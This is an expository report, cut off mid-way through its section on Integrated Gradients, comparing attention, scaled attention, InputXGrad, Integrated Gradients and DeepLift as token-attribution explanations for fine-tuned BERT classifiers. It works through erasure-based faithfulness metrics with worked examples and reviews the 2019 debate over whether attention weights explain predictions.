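# Attention, InputXGrad, Integrated Gradients and DeepLift as explanations of fine-tuned transformer classifiers

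## Ranking the words behind a classifier's decision, and testing the ranking

A text classifier sorts documents into categories, for example film reviews into positive and negative. A common way to build one is to take a transformer (a type of neural network) that has already learned the general patterns of a language from a very large body of text, and train it further on labelled examples of the task. The resulting fine-tuned classifier returns a label and a probability, but does not show which words led to them.

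Attribution methods are meant to explain a single prediction by giving each input token an importance score. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit a transformer reads. Five of these methods recur in work on fine-tuned transformer classifiers. Attention uses weights the network already computes as importance scores, and scaled attention multiplies those weights by a gradient. InputXGrad and Integrated Gradients use gradients with respect to the input, and DeepLift compares the network's internal activity on the real text with its activity on a neutral input.

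Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Anyone using one of these rankings therefore needs a way to test whether it is good.

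### From a film review to a probability

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a widely used collection of sentences from film reviews, contains the line "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior". A human reader takes it as praise, despite the words "painfully" and "bad".

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the transformer that most of the relevant experiments use. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, so common words stay whole and rarer ones are split into pieces. It adds a classification token before the text to represent the whole sequence. Every token then becomes an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version, BERT-base). The embedding is the sum of one part for the token's identity, one for its position, and one that marks which sentence it belongs to when the input is a pair.

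The embeddings pass through 12 layers, and in each layer the tokens exchange information by self-attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the operation as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For each token, the layer computes three vectors from the token's current state, called the query, the key and the value. To update "funny", the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sequence, divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for "funny" is the sum of all the values, multiplied by these weights. BERT-base does this 12 times in parallel in each layer, and each of these parallel computations is called a head. After a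 few layers, the vector at the position of "funny" contains a lot of information from "painfully" and "ode", which is one reason why you can't tell which word led to the decision just by looking inside the model.

At the end, the classifier multiplies the final vector of the classification token by a small matrix with one row per class, then applies softmax again to get probabilities, such as 0.95 for positive and 0.05 for negative. Fine-tuning adds only this matrix. The rest of the network starts with values from pretraining, in which BERT learned to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning then adjusts all of them. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) reports an F1 score of 90.1 out of 100 for a classifier fine-tuned on the 6,920 labelled training sentences in SST. F1 combines the share of a class's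 members that the classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct.

A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to some number inside the network. If the gradient of the positive probability with respect to one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "funny" is 0.2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.002. A gradient-based method has to reduce the 768 slopes for each token to one score. The slopes hold only for small changes, so they may not predict the effect of deleting a word, which is a larger change.

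### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes some of the people who want such explanations. A clinician wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. A developer investigating a wrong prediction wants to find the spurious feature behind it, and a misleading explanation leads them to fix the wrong thing. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its principal reasons, and these must be the ones the model actually used.

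All of these people need explanations that are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human, and criticize researchers for confusing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because nothing about it prompts the judge to doubt it.

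Chrysostomou and Aletras ran a film review through several BERT classifiers and highlighted the tokens that scaled attention ranked highest. With classifiers trained on film reviews, the highlights included "funny". With a classifier trained on Yelp restaurant reviews, the highlight fell mostly on "behavior", which they considered more typical of restaurant reviews. If the Yelp classifier did rely on "behavior", then "behavior" is the faithful explanation, even though most people would prefer "funny". The odd highlight would then be useful because it exposes a pattern the classifier learned from restaurant reviews.

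Asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with the correct labels, since an explanation should be equally faithful whether the prediction is right or wrong. Even an improvement in users' performance at their task is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model made its predictions.

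We can test a ranking of tokens by erasing some of them and rerunning the model. Erasing the top-ranked tokens should change the prediction, but erasing the bottom-ranked ones should not. Such erasure tests assume that the parts of an input differ in importance and contribute independently of one another, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out without endorsing. Independence is doubtful for a phrase like "not bad", where the effect of each word depends on the other. A separate concern is that text with missing words may mislead the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against a pass-or-fail verdict. Any ranking simplifies the network, so it will always be wrong on some input. The useful question is how faithful the ranking is to the model, and answering it requires a numerical measure.

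### Two numbers from erasure

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label, proposed the pair of measures that most later work has adopted. Take the top-ranked tokens as a set and call the set the rationale, $R$. Then run the classifier three times, always recording the probability of the class it predicted from the full text: once on the full text ($p$), once on the rationale alone ($p_R$), and once on the text without the rationale ($p_{\setminus R}$). The original definitions are

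$$\text{sufficiency}=p-p_R \qquad\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=p-p_{\setminus R}$$

Sufficiency measures how much the model's confidence drops when the input contains only the rationale, so in this form a low value is good. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when the rationale is removed from the input, so a high value is good.

Testing a model both on the chosen words alone and on the text without them is useful because a text can contain the same evidence twice, and because words can depend on each other. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied both measures to evidence that people had marked. In one example, an abusive Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, of which the annotator had marked one. The marked attack was perfectly sufficient for the model's prediction, but removing it lowered the model's confidence by only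 0.001 because the other attack remained. In another example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the next. Removing "sits" and "laying" lowered the model's confidence by 0.999, but those two words alone left it with almost no confidence in the prediction. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model not having learned that the two words contradict each other.

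Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same prediction in opposite orders. A developer who reports only one of these measures therefore partly determines which explanation appears better.

Carton and colleagues also changed the formulas, and the main studies of the five methods use their version. They turned sufficiency round so that higher is better, and they cut off negative drops at zero:

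$$\text{Suff}(R)=1-\max(0,\;p-p_R) \qquad\qquad \text{Comp}(R)=\max(0,\;p-p_{\setminus R})$$

Then they rescaled both. Their motive was that some classifiers favour one class before reading a word. The classifier for Wikipedia comments predicted "no attack" for an empty input, and so, for a harmless comment, a rationale with no tokens in it at all earned a sufficiency of 0.971. To correct for this they measured the probability $p_0$ that the model gives the predicted class when it gets no information. (Carton and colleagues used an empty input; Chrysostomou and Aletras use a sequence of all-zero embeddings.) The gap between $p$ and $p_0$, which they named the null difference, is everything that the text contributes to the prediction, and the normalised scores are shares of it:

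$$\text{NormSuff}(R)=\frac{\text{Suff}(R)-\text{Suff}(0)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)} \qquad\qquad \text{NormComp}(R)=\frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}$$

Here $\text{Suff}(0)$ is the sufficiency of the input without information, and both denominators equal the null difference. Carton and colleagues clip both results to the range from 0 to 1.

### A worked example

In the film review example, with invented probabilities, the classifier gives the full text a 0.95 probability of being positive. An attribution method ranks "painfully" and "funny" highest. The classifier gives 0.80 for those two words alone, 0.60 for the remainder, "A ode to bad behavior", and 0.50 for the all-zero input.

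In the original form, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. For the normalised form, $\text{Suff}(R)$ is 0.85, $\text{Suff}(0)$ is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and the null difference is 0.45. Normalised sufficiency comes to (0.85 − 0.55) / 0.45 = 0.67, and normalised comprehensiveness to 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78. In words, the text as a whole lifts the probability by 0.45; the rationale alone achieves two thirds of that lift, and taking the rationale away destroys rather more than three quarters of it. (The two shares need not add up to 1.)

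The weak spot is the denominator. Keep the review, the rationale and the first three probabilities as they are, and change only what the model gives for the all-zero input:

| Probability for the all-zero input | Null difference | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 (clipped from 2.33) |
| 0.93 | 0.02 | 0 (clipped from −6.5) | 1 (clipped from 17.5) |

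In the bottom row, the scores are no longer a fine-grained measure. A rationale that gives 0.93 alone would earn a normalised sufficiency of 0, one that gives 0.94 would earn 0.5, and one that gives 0.95 would earn 1. If the all-zero input gives a probability at least as high as the full text does, the null difference is zero and the formulas divide by zero. These problems can affect models that lean strongly towards one class, which are the models for which Carton and colleagues wanted the correction. Normalisation did help them on average, since harmless Wikipedia comments no longer had deceptively high sufficiency. However, the score for a single text with a small null difference is not very reliable.

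Clipping also hides cases where the words outside the rationale lower the probability of the predicted class. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) shows an SST sentence for which the human-marked words "the greatest family-oriented" alone give a higher probability of positive than the full sentence does. The original sufficiency formula gives a negative value here, and for ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, the values were negative overall across the paper's datasets. The clipped formula treats the negative value as zero and gives the best possible score. Clipping affects comprehensiveness too. If deleting some irrelevant tokens lowers the probability by 0.05 on one review and raises it by 0.05 on the next, the original measure averages to zero, but the clipped one averages to 0.025 before normalisation, so noise alone slightly raises the score.

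### Rationale lengths and random rankings

An attribution method ranks tokens, but someone still has to decide how many from the top make up the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues avoided choosing a single length by averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Chrysostomou and Aletras average over 2, 10, 20 and 50%, and they use the same normalised formulas in a companion study, *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2022). The number of tokens in each percentage depends on the length of the text. Two per cent is about five tokens in an average review from the IMDB film collection, but only a third of a token in an average SST sentence.

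Averaging over several rationale lengths also makes the score depend partly on the order of the tokens. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) points out that, at any one length, both tests treat all the tokens in the rationale alike, so two methods that pick the same ten tokens in a different order get the same score. With several lengths, a method that ranks the decisive token first scores better at the shorter lengths than one that ranks it tenth.

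To judge whether a normalised sufficiency of 0.67 is good, researchers usually compare it with a random baseline, which is the score a ranking gets on the same test when it orders the tokens at random. This baseline is above zero because a random handful of tokens often includes some that the classifier's decision depends on. On SST, Chrysostomou and Aletras measured random baselines of 0.38 for sufficiency and 0.19 for comprehensiveness.

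The averages in this line of work very probably have a maximum of 0.8, not 1, because the sum over four lengths seems to have been divided by five. On SST, the random ranking's sufficiency was 0.42, 0.43 and 0.45 at lengths of 2, 10 and 20%, yet its reported average was 0.38. If that were a plain mean of four lengths, the score at 50% would have to be 0.22, which would mean that keeping half the words works far worse than keeping one in fifty. If the sum was divided by five, the score at 50% would be 0.60, which is believable. The formula of DeYoung and colleagues does divide by one more than the number of lengths, because it counts a rationale of length zero. Comparisons between methods on the same dataset are unaffected.

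Comparisons between papers are riskier because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are still used in several versions in 2026. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) keeps the unclipped form, with rationale lengths from 10 to 50%. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026), a higher sufficiency score is worse, as in the original definition, so a rise from 0.116 to 0.159 is a decline in quality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) ignores probabilities and records only whether the predicted label changes. By that standard, the rationale in the worked example is perfectly sufficient but not comprehensive at all, because the label is still "positive" at both 0.80 and 0.60. Carton and colleagues advise against careless comparison across models even when the formula is the same, and they found that one model's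 scores can keep changing during training after its accuracy has settled.

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean the random ranking or that ranking's score. It can also mean the neutral input, usually all-zero embeddings, with which Integrated Gradients and DeepLift compare the actual input. Chrysostomou and Aletras use the word both ways within a few lines of each other. To avoid confusion, this report uses "random baseline" for the score of a random ordering and "reference input" for the neutral input.

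## The case for attention weights, raw and scaled

Attention takes the least computation of the five scores. A transformer computes its attention weights every time it labels a text, so a developer only has to save them. InputXGrad needs an extra backward pass through the network to get the gradients, and Integrated Gradients needs many.

Training adjusts the attention weights together with the rest of the network, and a token with a weight of zero adds nothing to the layer's output. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) therefore find it sensible to treat attention as a partial view into the model.

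BERT's classification layer uses only the final vector of the classification token, so any information that affects the label has to reach that token. *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023) scores words by the attention that the classification token gives them for this reason. *Learning to Explain* (2026) starts from the same fact and trains a small network to turn BERT's attention patterns into importance scores, without changing BERT. However, the small network learns to match evidence that people marked, so its success would support the plausibility of its scores more than their faithfulness.

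### Which weights the score uses

Each of BERT-base's 144 heads computes a weight for every pair of tokens. The usual attention score takes the last layer, keeps only the weights used to update the classification token, and averages them over the heads:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}$$

Here $A^{(L,h)}_{\text{CLS},\,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ of the last layer $L$ gives to token $i$ when it updates the classification token, and $H$ is the number of heads.

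Descriptions of the score differ slightly. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) take the weights from the "penultimate layer", which could mean the eleventh of the twelve layers, or the twelfth if they count the classification layer as the last. They also leave out special tokens and sum the weights of a split word's pieces, which favours words that BERT splits into many pieces.

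For an input of 20 tokens, BERT-base computes 57,600 attention weights (400 per head). The score uses only 240 of them, or 0.4%, and averages those to 20 numbers.

Raw attention also leaves out the value vectors. For each token, a head adds the attention weight times the value vector to the classification token. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 0.2 therefore contributes a vector of length 0.1. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.6, but attention ranks it lower. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) lists attention multiplied by the length of the value vector as a separate method, along with rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers.

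Residual connections add each layer's attention output to the token's existing vector, so whatever the classification token picked up in the first 11 layers carries over into the twelfth. If it took in "funny" in layer 6, the prediction could still depend on that word even if the last layer gave it almost no weight.

The most serious problem is probably that the vectors in the last layer already mix information from different tokens. Jain and colleagues conclude that attention weights over such vectors reflect unknown interactions between all the tokens, and that displaying them as a heatmap over the original words is misleading. A high weight means that the last layer drew on a position, but it doesn't show which words supplied the information there.

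### Scaling the weights by their gradients

Raw attention weights are all positive, so a word that counts against the prediction can score as high as one that supports it. In "A painfully funny ode to bad behavior", "painfully" and "funny" could both get large weights while pushing the label in opposite directions. The weights also don't depend on the class. The network computes them before it computes any class probabilities, so the explanations for "positive" and "negative" would be identical.

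Scaled attention addresses both problems. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, introduced it as one of several ways to rank the inputs of an attention layer. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the model's output for the predicted class with respect to that weight. The reason this product makes sense is that it estimates the effect of removing the weight. If $\hat y$ is the output for the predicted class, setting $\alpha_i$ to zero while the other weights stay fixed gives approximately

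$$\hat y(\alpha_i=0)\;\approx\;\hat y-\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \alpha_i}$$

The product $\alpha_i\nabla\alpha_i$, where $\nabla\alpha_i$ is the gradient of the output with respect to $\alpha_i$, is therefore the expected drop in the output. A large weight can have a small product if changing the weight hardly affects the output.

| | Attention weight | Gradient | Scaled attention |
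|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Token B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Token C | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.08 |

Attention ranks these three tokens A, B, C. Scaled attention ranks them B, A, C, and the negative score for C means it counts against the predicted class. In a classifier with two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients for the other class are the same numbers with the opposite sign. An explanation of why the model did not choose that class would therefore give −0.05, −0.27 and 0.08. Ranking by absolute value would give B, C, A.

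The product is only a straight-line approximation, and a fall from 0.5 to 0 is a large change. It also assumes that the other weights stay where they are. Serrano and Smith, when they erase a weight, scale up the remaining ones so that they add up to 1 again. With that rule, the straight-line estimate of the change becomes

$$\Delta\hat y\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\left(\bar g-g_i\right)$$

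where $g_i$ is the token's gradient and $\bar g$ is the average gradient weighted by attention, here 0.24. Erasing B lowers the output by 0.28, but erasing A now raises it by 0.14, even though A has a positive score. The weight that A gives up goes mostly to B, which supports the prediction more strongly.

With several heads, the order of multiplying and averaging also affects the score. Suppose a token has weights of 0.6 and 0 in two heads, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying within each head and then averaging gives 0.15, but averaging first and then multiplying gives 0. Scaling can also extend beyond the last layer. *Grad-SAM* (2022) combines attention with its gradients in several layers of a fine-tuned BERT.

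### The dispute over attention in 2019

By 2019, it was common to present attention weights as explanations, and three papers that year tested this practice. Most of their classifiers were recurrent networks, and none were transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates a running state at each step (LSTMs and GRUs are the common types). Many run in both directions, so the state at each position can contain information from the whole text. In the simplest design, a single attention layer gives every state a weight, and the classifier predicts the label from the weighted sum.

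Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention explains a prediction, its weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

To check the first, Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when one word is missing. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of tokens in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. For an LSTM on SST, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.40 for one class and 0.38 for the other, which means agreement on about 70% of pairs. On a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, the averages were only 0.08 and 0.13. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the recurrent network, since τ on SST rose to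 0.69 when they replaced it with a simple network that processes each word separately.

Low agreement does not show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace say that gradients are not a ground truth. They also concede that a random ordering of many irrelevant words could lower τ. But on nearly every dataset, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, which is hard to explain by noise alone.

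For the second check, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for that review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched for such alternatives on every text, looking for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the class probabilities by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. In many cases the search got close to the maximum. An exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are strong evidence and moving attention away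 from them did change positive predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with gradients convincing, but not the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, separately for each text, and no trained model had produced the alternative weights. An average IMDB review in their data has 179 tokens, and a two-class classifier reduces all of them to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention as *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one.

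"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several checks for LSTM classifiers. One gave every token the same weight to see whether the classifier got worse. The F1 score hardly changed on news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, and fell from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. Where equal weights work just as well, the classifier does not need attention, so finding alternative weights proves little. The paper therefore dropped the two news datasets and called SST borderline.

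Another check was to hand the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights are arbitrary, they should be of no use to it. The F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
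| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights beat those the simple classifier learned for itself. This is good evidence that attention finds words useful for the task. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since a word can help predict the label without being what the LSTM relied on for a particular text.

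The adversary in the bottom row was Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to the problem of detached weights. They trained a complete second LSTM to copy the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the predictions of the adversary ($a$) are from those of the original model ($b$). The second rewards a difference in attention, and $\lambda$ sets its importance.

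Such adversaries exist. On IMDB, one adversary's attention diverged from the original by an average of 0.405, while its predicted probabilities differed by an average of only 0.014. By comparison, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens have a divergence of 0.37 from the same weights swapped. On SST the divergence was 0.514. These divergences were smaller than those that Jain and Wallace found by treating each text separately, and the simple classifier did badly with the adversary's weights except on anemia. But Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that the results are a reason for caution for anyone who wants to use attention as the one true explanation of a prediction.

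*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that the adversary in this experiment has to repeat the original model's mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. Without that requirement, the search might have found attention that differed more from the original. However, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be easy to manipulate partly because the classification tasks are simple.

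The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both found that at least some LSTM classifiers can make almost the same prediction with very different attention weights. That is a problem for anyone who reads a heatmap as the only reason for a prediction. This leaves open whether the top-ranked tokens matter more than the others, which one can test by removing them.

### How much to remove before the label flips

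Serrano and Smith tested this by setting some attention weights to zero, scaling up the rest, and checking whether the predicted label changed, which they call a decision flip. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Before the attention layer, some classifiers used GRUs, some used convolutions, which combine a word only with its close neighbours, and some did not combine words at all.

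Serrano and Smith first removed the highest attention weight and compared the effect with that of removing another weight at random. The highest weight usually had the larger effect, as it should if weights reflect importance. But in 84.2 to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label. These figures are for a GRU model whose final attention layer weighs whole sentences, often ten or fewer per text, so one might expect the top sentence to matter more. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread over a text. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

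They then removed weights in ranked order, highest first, until the label flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. Attention often needed fewer than a random order, but it did clearly worse than ranking by the gradient alone. In every model that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Scaled attention often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient ranking.

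This test somewhat favours scaled attention, because it sets weights to zero and the product of weight and gradient estimates the effect of doing so. It also assesses rankings of the inputs to the attention layer, which are already mixtures of words, so a ranking could do well here and still identify the wrong words in the text.

The amount of mixing between words made a large difference. With recurrent networks, the predicted label often stayed the same until a large share of the weights had been removed. With convolutions it changed after far fewer removals, and with no mixing it changed after fewer still. In that last case, attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. This fits the higher agreement that Jain and Wallace found when they removed the recurrent network.

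### Do the results carry over to BERT?

The figures from 2019 do not transfer directly to BERT. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs, Jain and Wallace based their main conclusions on LSTMs, and Serrano and Smith warn that models with many heads or with self-attention may behave differently. In BERT, changing the last layer's weights also leaves 11 other layers of attention untouched. But both papers that varied the amount of mixing between tokens found that raw attention gets worse as mixing increases. BERT mixes every token with every other one in each layer, so there is little reason to expect raw attention to do better there.

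Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, studied five types of network, including BERT. They deleted tokens from the text, which is a more direct test than setting attention weights to zero. However, their BERT results are about an extra attention layer rather than BERT's own attention. To match the other networks, they put this layer on top of BERT, with its own trained query vector, and predicted the label from the weighted sum of all the token vectors.

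Their proposal, task-scaling, is meant to counteract the mixing. The extra layer normally computes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is BERT's final vector for token $i$. Task-scaling adds a factor:

$$c=\sum_i h_i\,\alpha_i\,s_{x_i}$$

The new factor $s_{x_i}$ depends only on the word at position $i$. In the linear version, the model learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by it and adds up the entries. The feature-wise version learns a separate number for every entry of the embedding, and the convolutional version applies a small filter to the result of the linear one.

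The table gives the fraction of tokens that had to be deleted to flip BERT's decision, averaged over five datasets and two kinds of attention function. Lower fractions are better.

| Ranking | No task-scaling | Linear | Feature-wise | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gradient of the attention weight | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Scaled attention | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

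Without task-scaling, both attention and scaled attention do poorly on BERT. More than half the text must be removed before the label changes, and removing only the top token changes it in 4.8% of cases with attention and 5.7% with scaled attention. Scaling by the gradient helps, but the gradient alone does just as well. In the network that processes each word separately, by contrast, scaling cut the fraction of text that had to be removed to change the label from 0.41 to 0.17.

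The linear and feature-wise versions of task-scaling improve all three rankings considerably. The loss in accuracy is usually small, though on SST the feature-wise version lowered BERT's F1 score from 0.91 to 0.85 with one of the attention functions. A bigger limitation is that task-scaling changes the classifier and requires retraining it, so it cannot be used to explain a model that is already deployed.

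It also raises the question of whether the rankings got better or the new classifiers are just easier to flip. The results for word omission, which ranks words by how much the prediction drops when each is deleted, suggest that the rankings got better. Flipping BERT's prediction with word omission took an average of 0.44 of the tokens both with and without linear task-scaling. If the new classifiers were just easier to flip, that figure should have fallen too.

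Chrysostomou and Aletras also compare scaled attention on the task-scaled models with other methods on the ordinary ones, but most of scaled attention's large advantage there comes from the change to the classifier. Scaled attention needs about 0.30 of the tokens on the task-scaled BERT, against 0.55 for Integrated Gradients and 0.73 for InputXGrad on the ordinary BERT. When those two methods are also applied to the task-scaled BERT, they need 0.32 and 0.38. Without task-scaling, scaled attention needs 0.52, slightly less than Integrated Gradients but more than word omission.

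An ordinary fine-tuned BERT has no extra attention layer, so the weights have to come from inside the network. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested such a classifier, obtaining the weights as Jain and colleagues did, and scaled attention beat a random ranking on every dataset. Others would rather abandon attention, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) presents gradient-based and other saliency methods, which score the input tokens directly, as alternatives.

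## The case for InputXGrad and Integrated Gradients

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova find that most papers treating attention as explanation implicitly assume the explanation is for a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to identify those words directly. They usually take into account the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step. Gradients take about one line of code to compute, and researchers even test attention by comparing it with them, so Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers don't use gradients in the first place.

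This is a position paper without experiments, and it doesn't endorse any particular saliency method. Its argument doesn't show that a method covering the whole network will rank tokens well. In the 2021 deletion tests on BERT, InputXGrad did worse than the raw weights of the extra attention layer, so the quality of a ranking also depends heavily on how the method traces the output back to the input tokens.

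### InputXGrad as an estimate of a token's contribution

InputXGrad multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the gradient of the output with respect to that number, and adds up the products:

$$s_i=x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{768}x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $f$ is the output for the predicted class, either its probability or its logit (the raw score before the softmax). As with scaled attention, the product is a straight-line estimate of what happens when something shrinks to zero, in this case the token's embedding:

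$$f(x\text{ with }x_i=0)\;\approx\;f(x)-s_i$$

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 2 and −1, with gradients of 0.1 and 0.3. The InputXGrad score is (2 × 0.1) + (−1 × 0.3) = −0.1, so the token counts slightly against the prediction. Bastings and Filippova call the gradient alone a measure of sensitivity, because it describes how strongly the output reacts to a change in the embedding. The product of the gradient and the embedding measures saliency, the effect of the actual embedding on the output.

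InputXGrad's estimate is exact in a linear model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who debug linear models routinely multiply each coefficient by the value of its feature. InputXGrad extends this practice to neural networks.

Transformers are far from linear, and Ali, Schnake and colleagues (*XAI for Transformers*, 2022) identify two parts that distort the product of input and gradient. They check whether the total of the scores stays the same as the scores pass back through each part of the network. The total may change in an attention head, because a token affects both the vectors that the head adds up and the weights it gives them. Some heads can therefore count for too much or too little in the explanation.

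The second part is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Ali and colleagues prove that

$$\text{total before}=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}}{\varepsilon+\text{Var}}\right)\times\text{total after}$$

where Var is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of the variance, only about 1% of the total survives. The reason is that doubling a vector hardly changes its normalised version. The output is therefore almost flat in the direction of the vector itself, and this is the direction in which InputXGrad measures the slope.

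BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer. Applying InputXGrad to the embeddings before this step should therefore give token scores close to zero, because the positive and negative products that make up each score cancel.

Ali and colleagues propose running InputXGrad with the attention weights and the normalisation factor held constant in the backward pass. They report better explanations than existing methods on most of their tasks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses the same correction for layer normalisation. But most comparisons of the five methods use plain InputXGrad.

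### Saturation and the path integral

In the toy model $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, each input could stand for a word that is enough on its own to determine the classifier's prediction. The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the limit of 1, so small changes to either input have no effect on the output. Both gradients are therefore 0, and InputXGrad gives both inputs a score of 0.

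InputXGrad's zeros correctly predict that removing either word alone leaves the output at 1, but not that removing both lowers it to 0. The Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks had the same structure. A developer can't rank the evidence when every piece scores 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) to deal with this problem, which is known as saturation. IG starts from a reference input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

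$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

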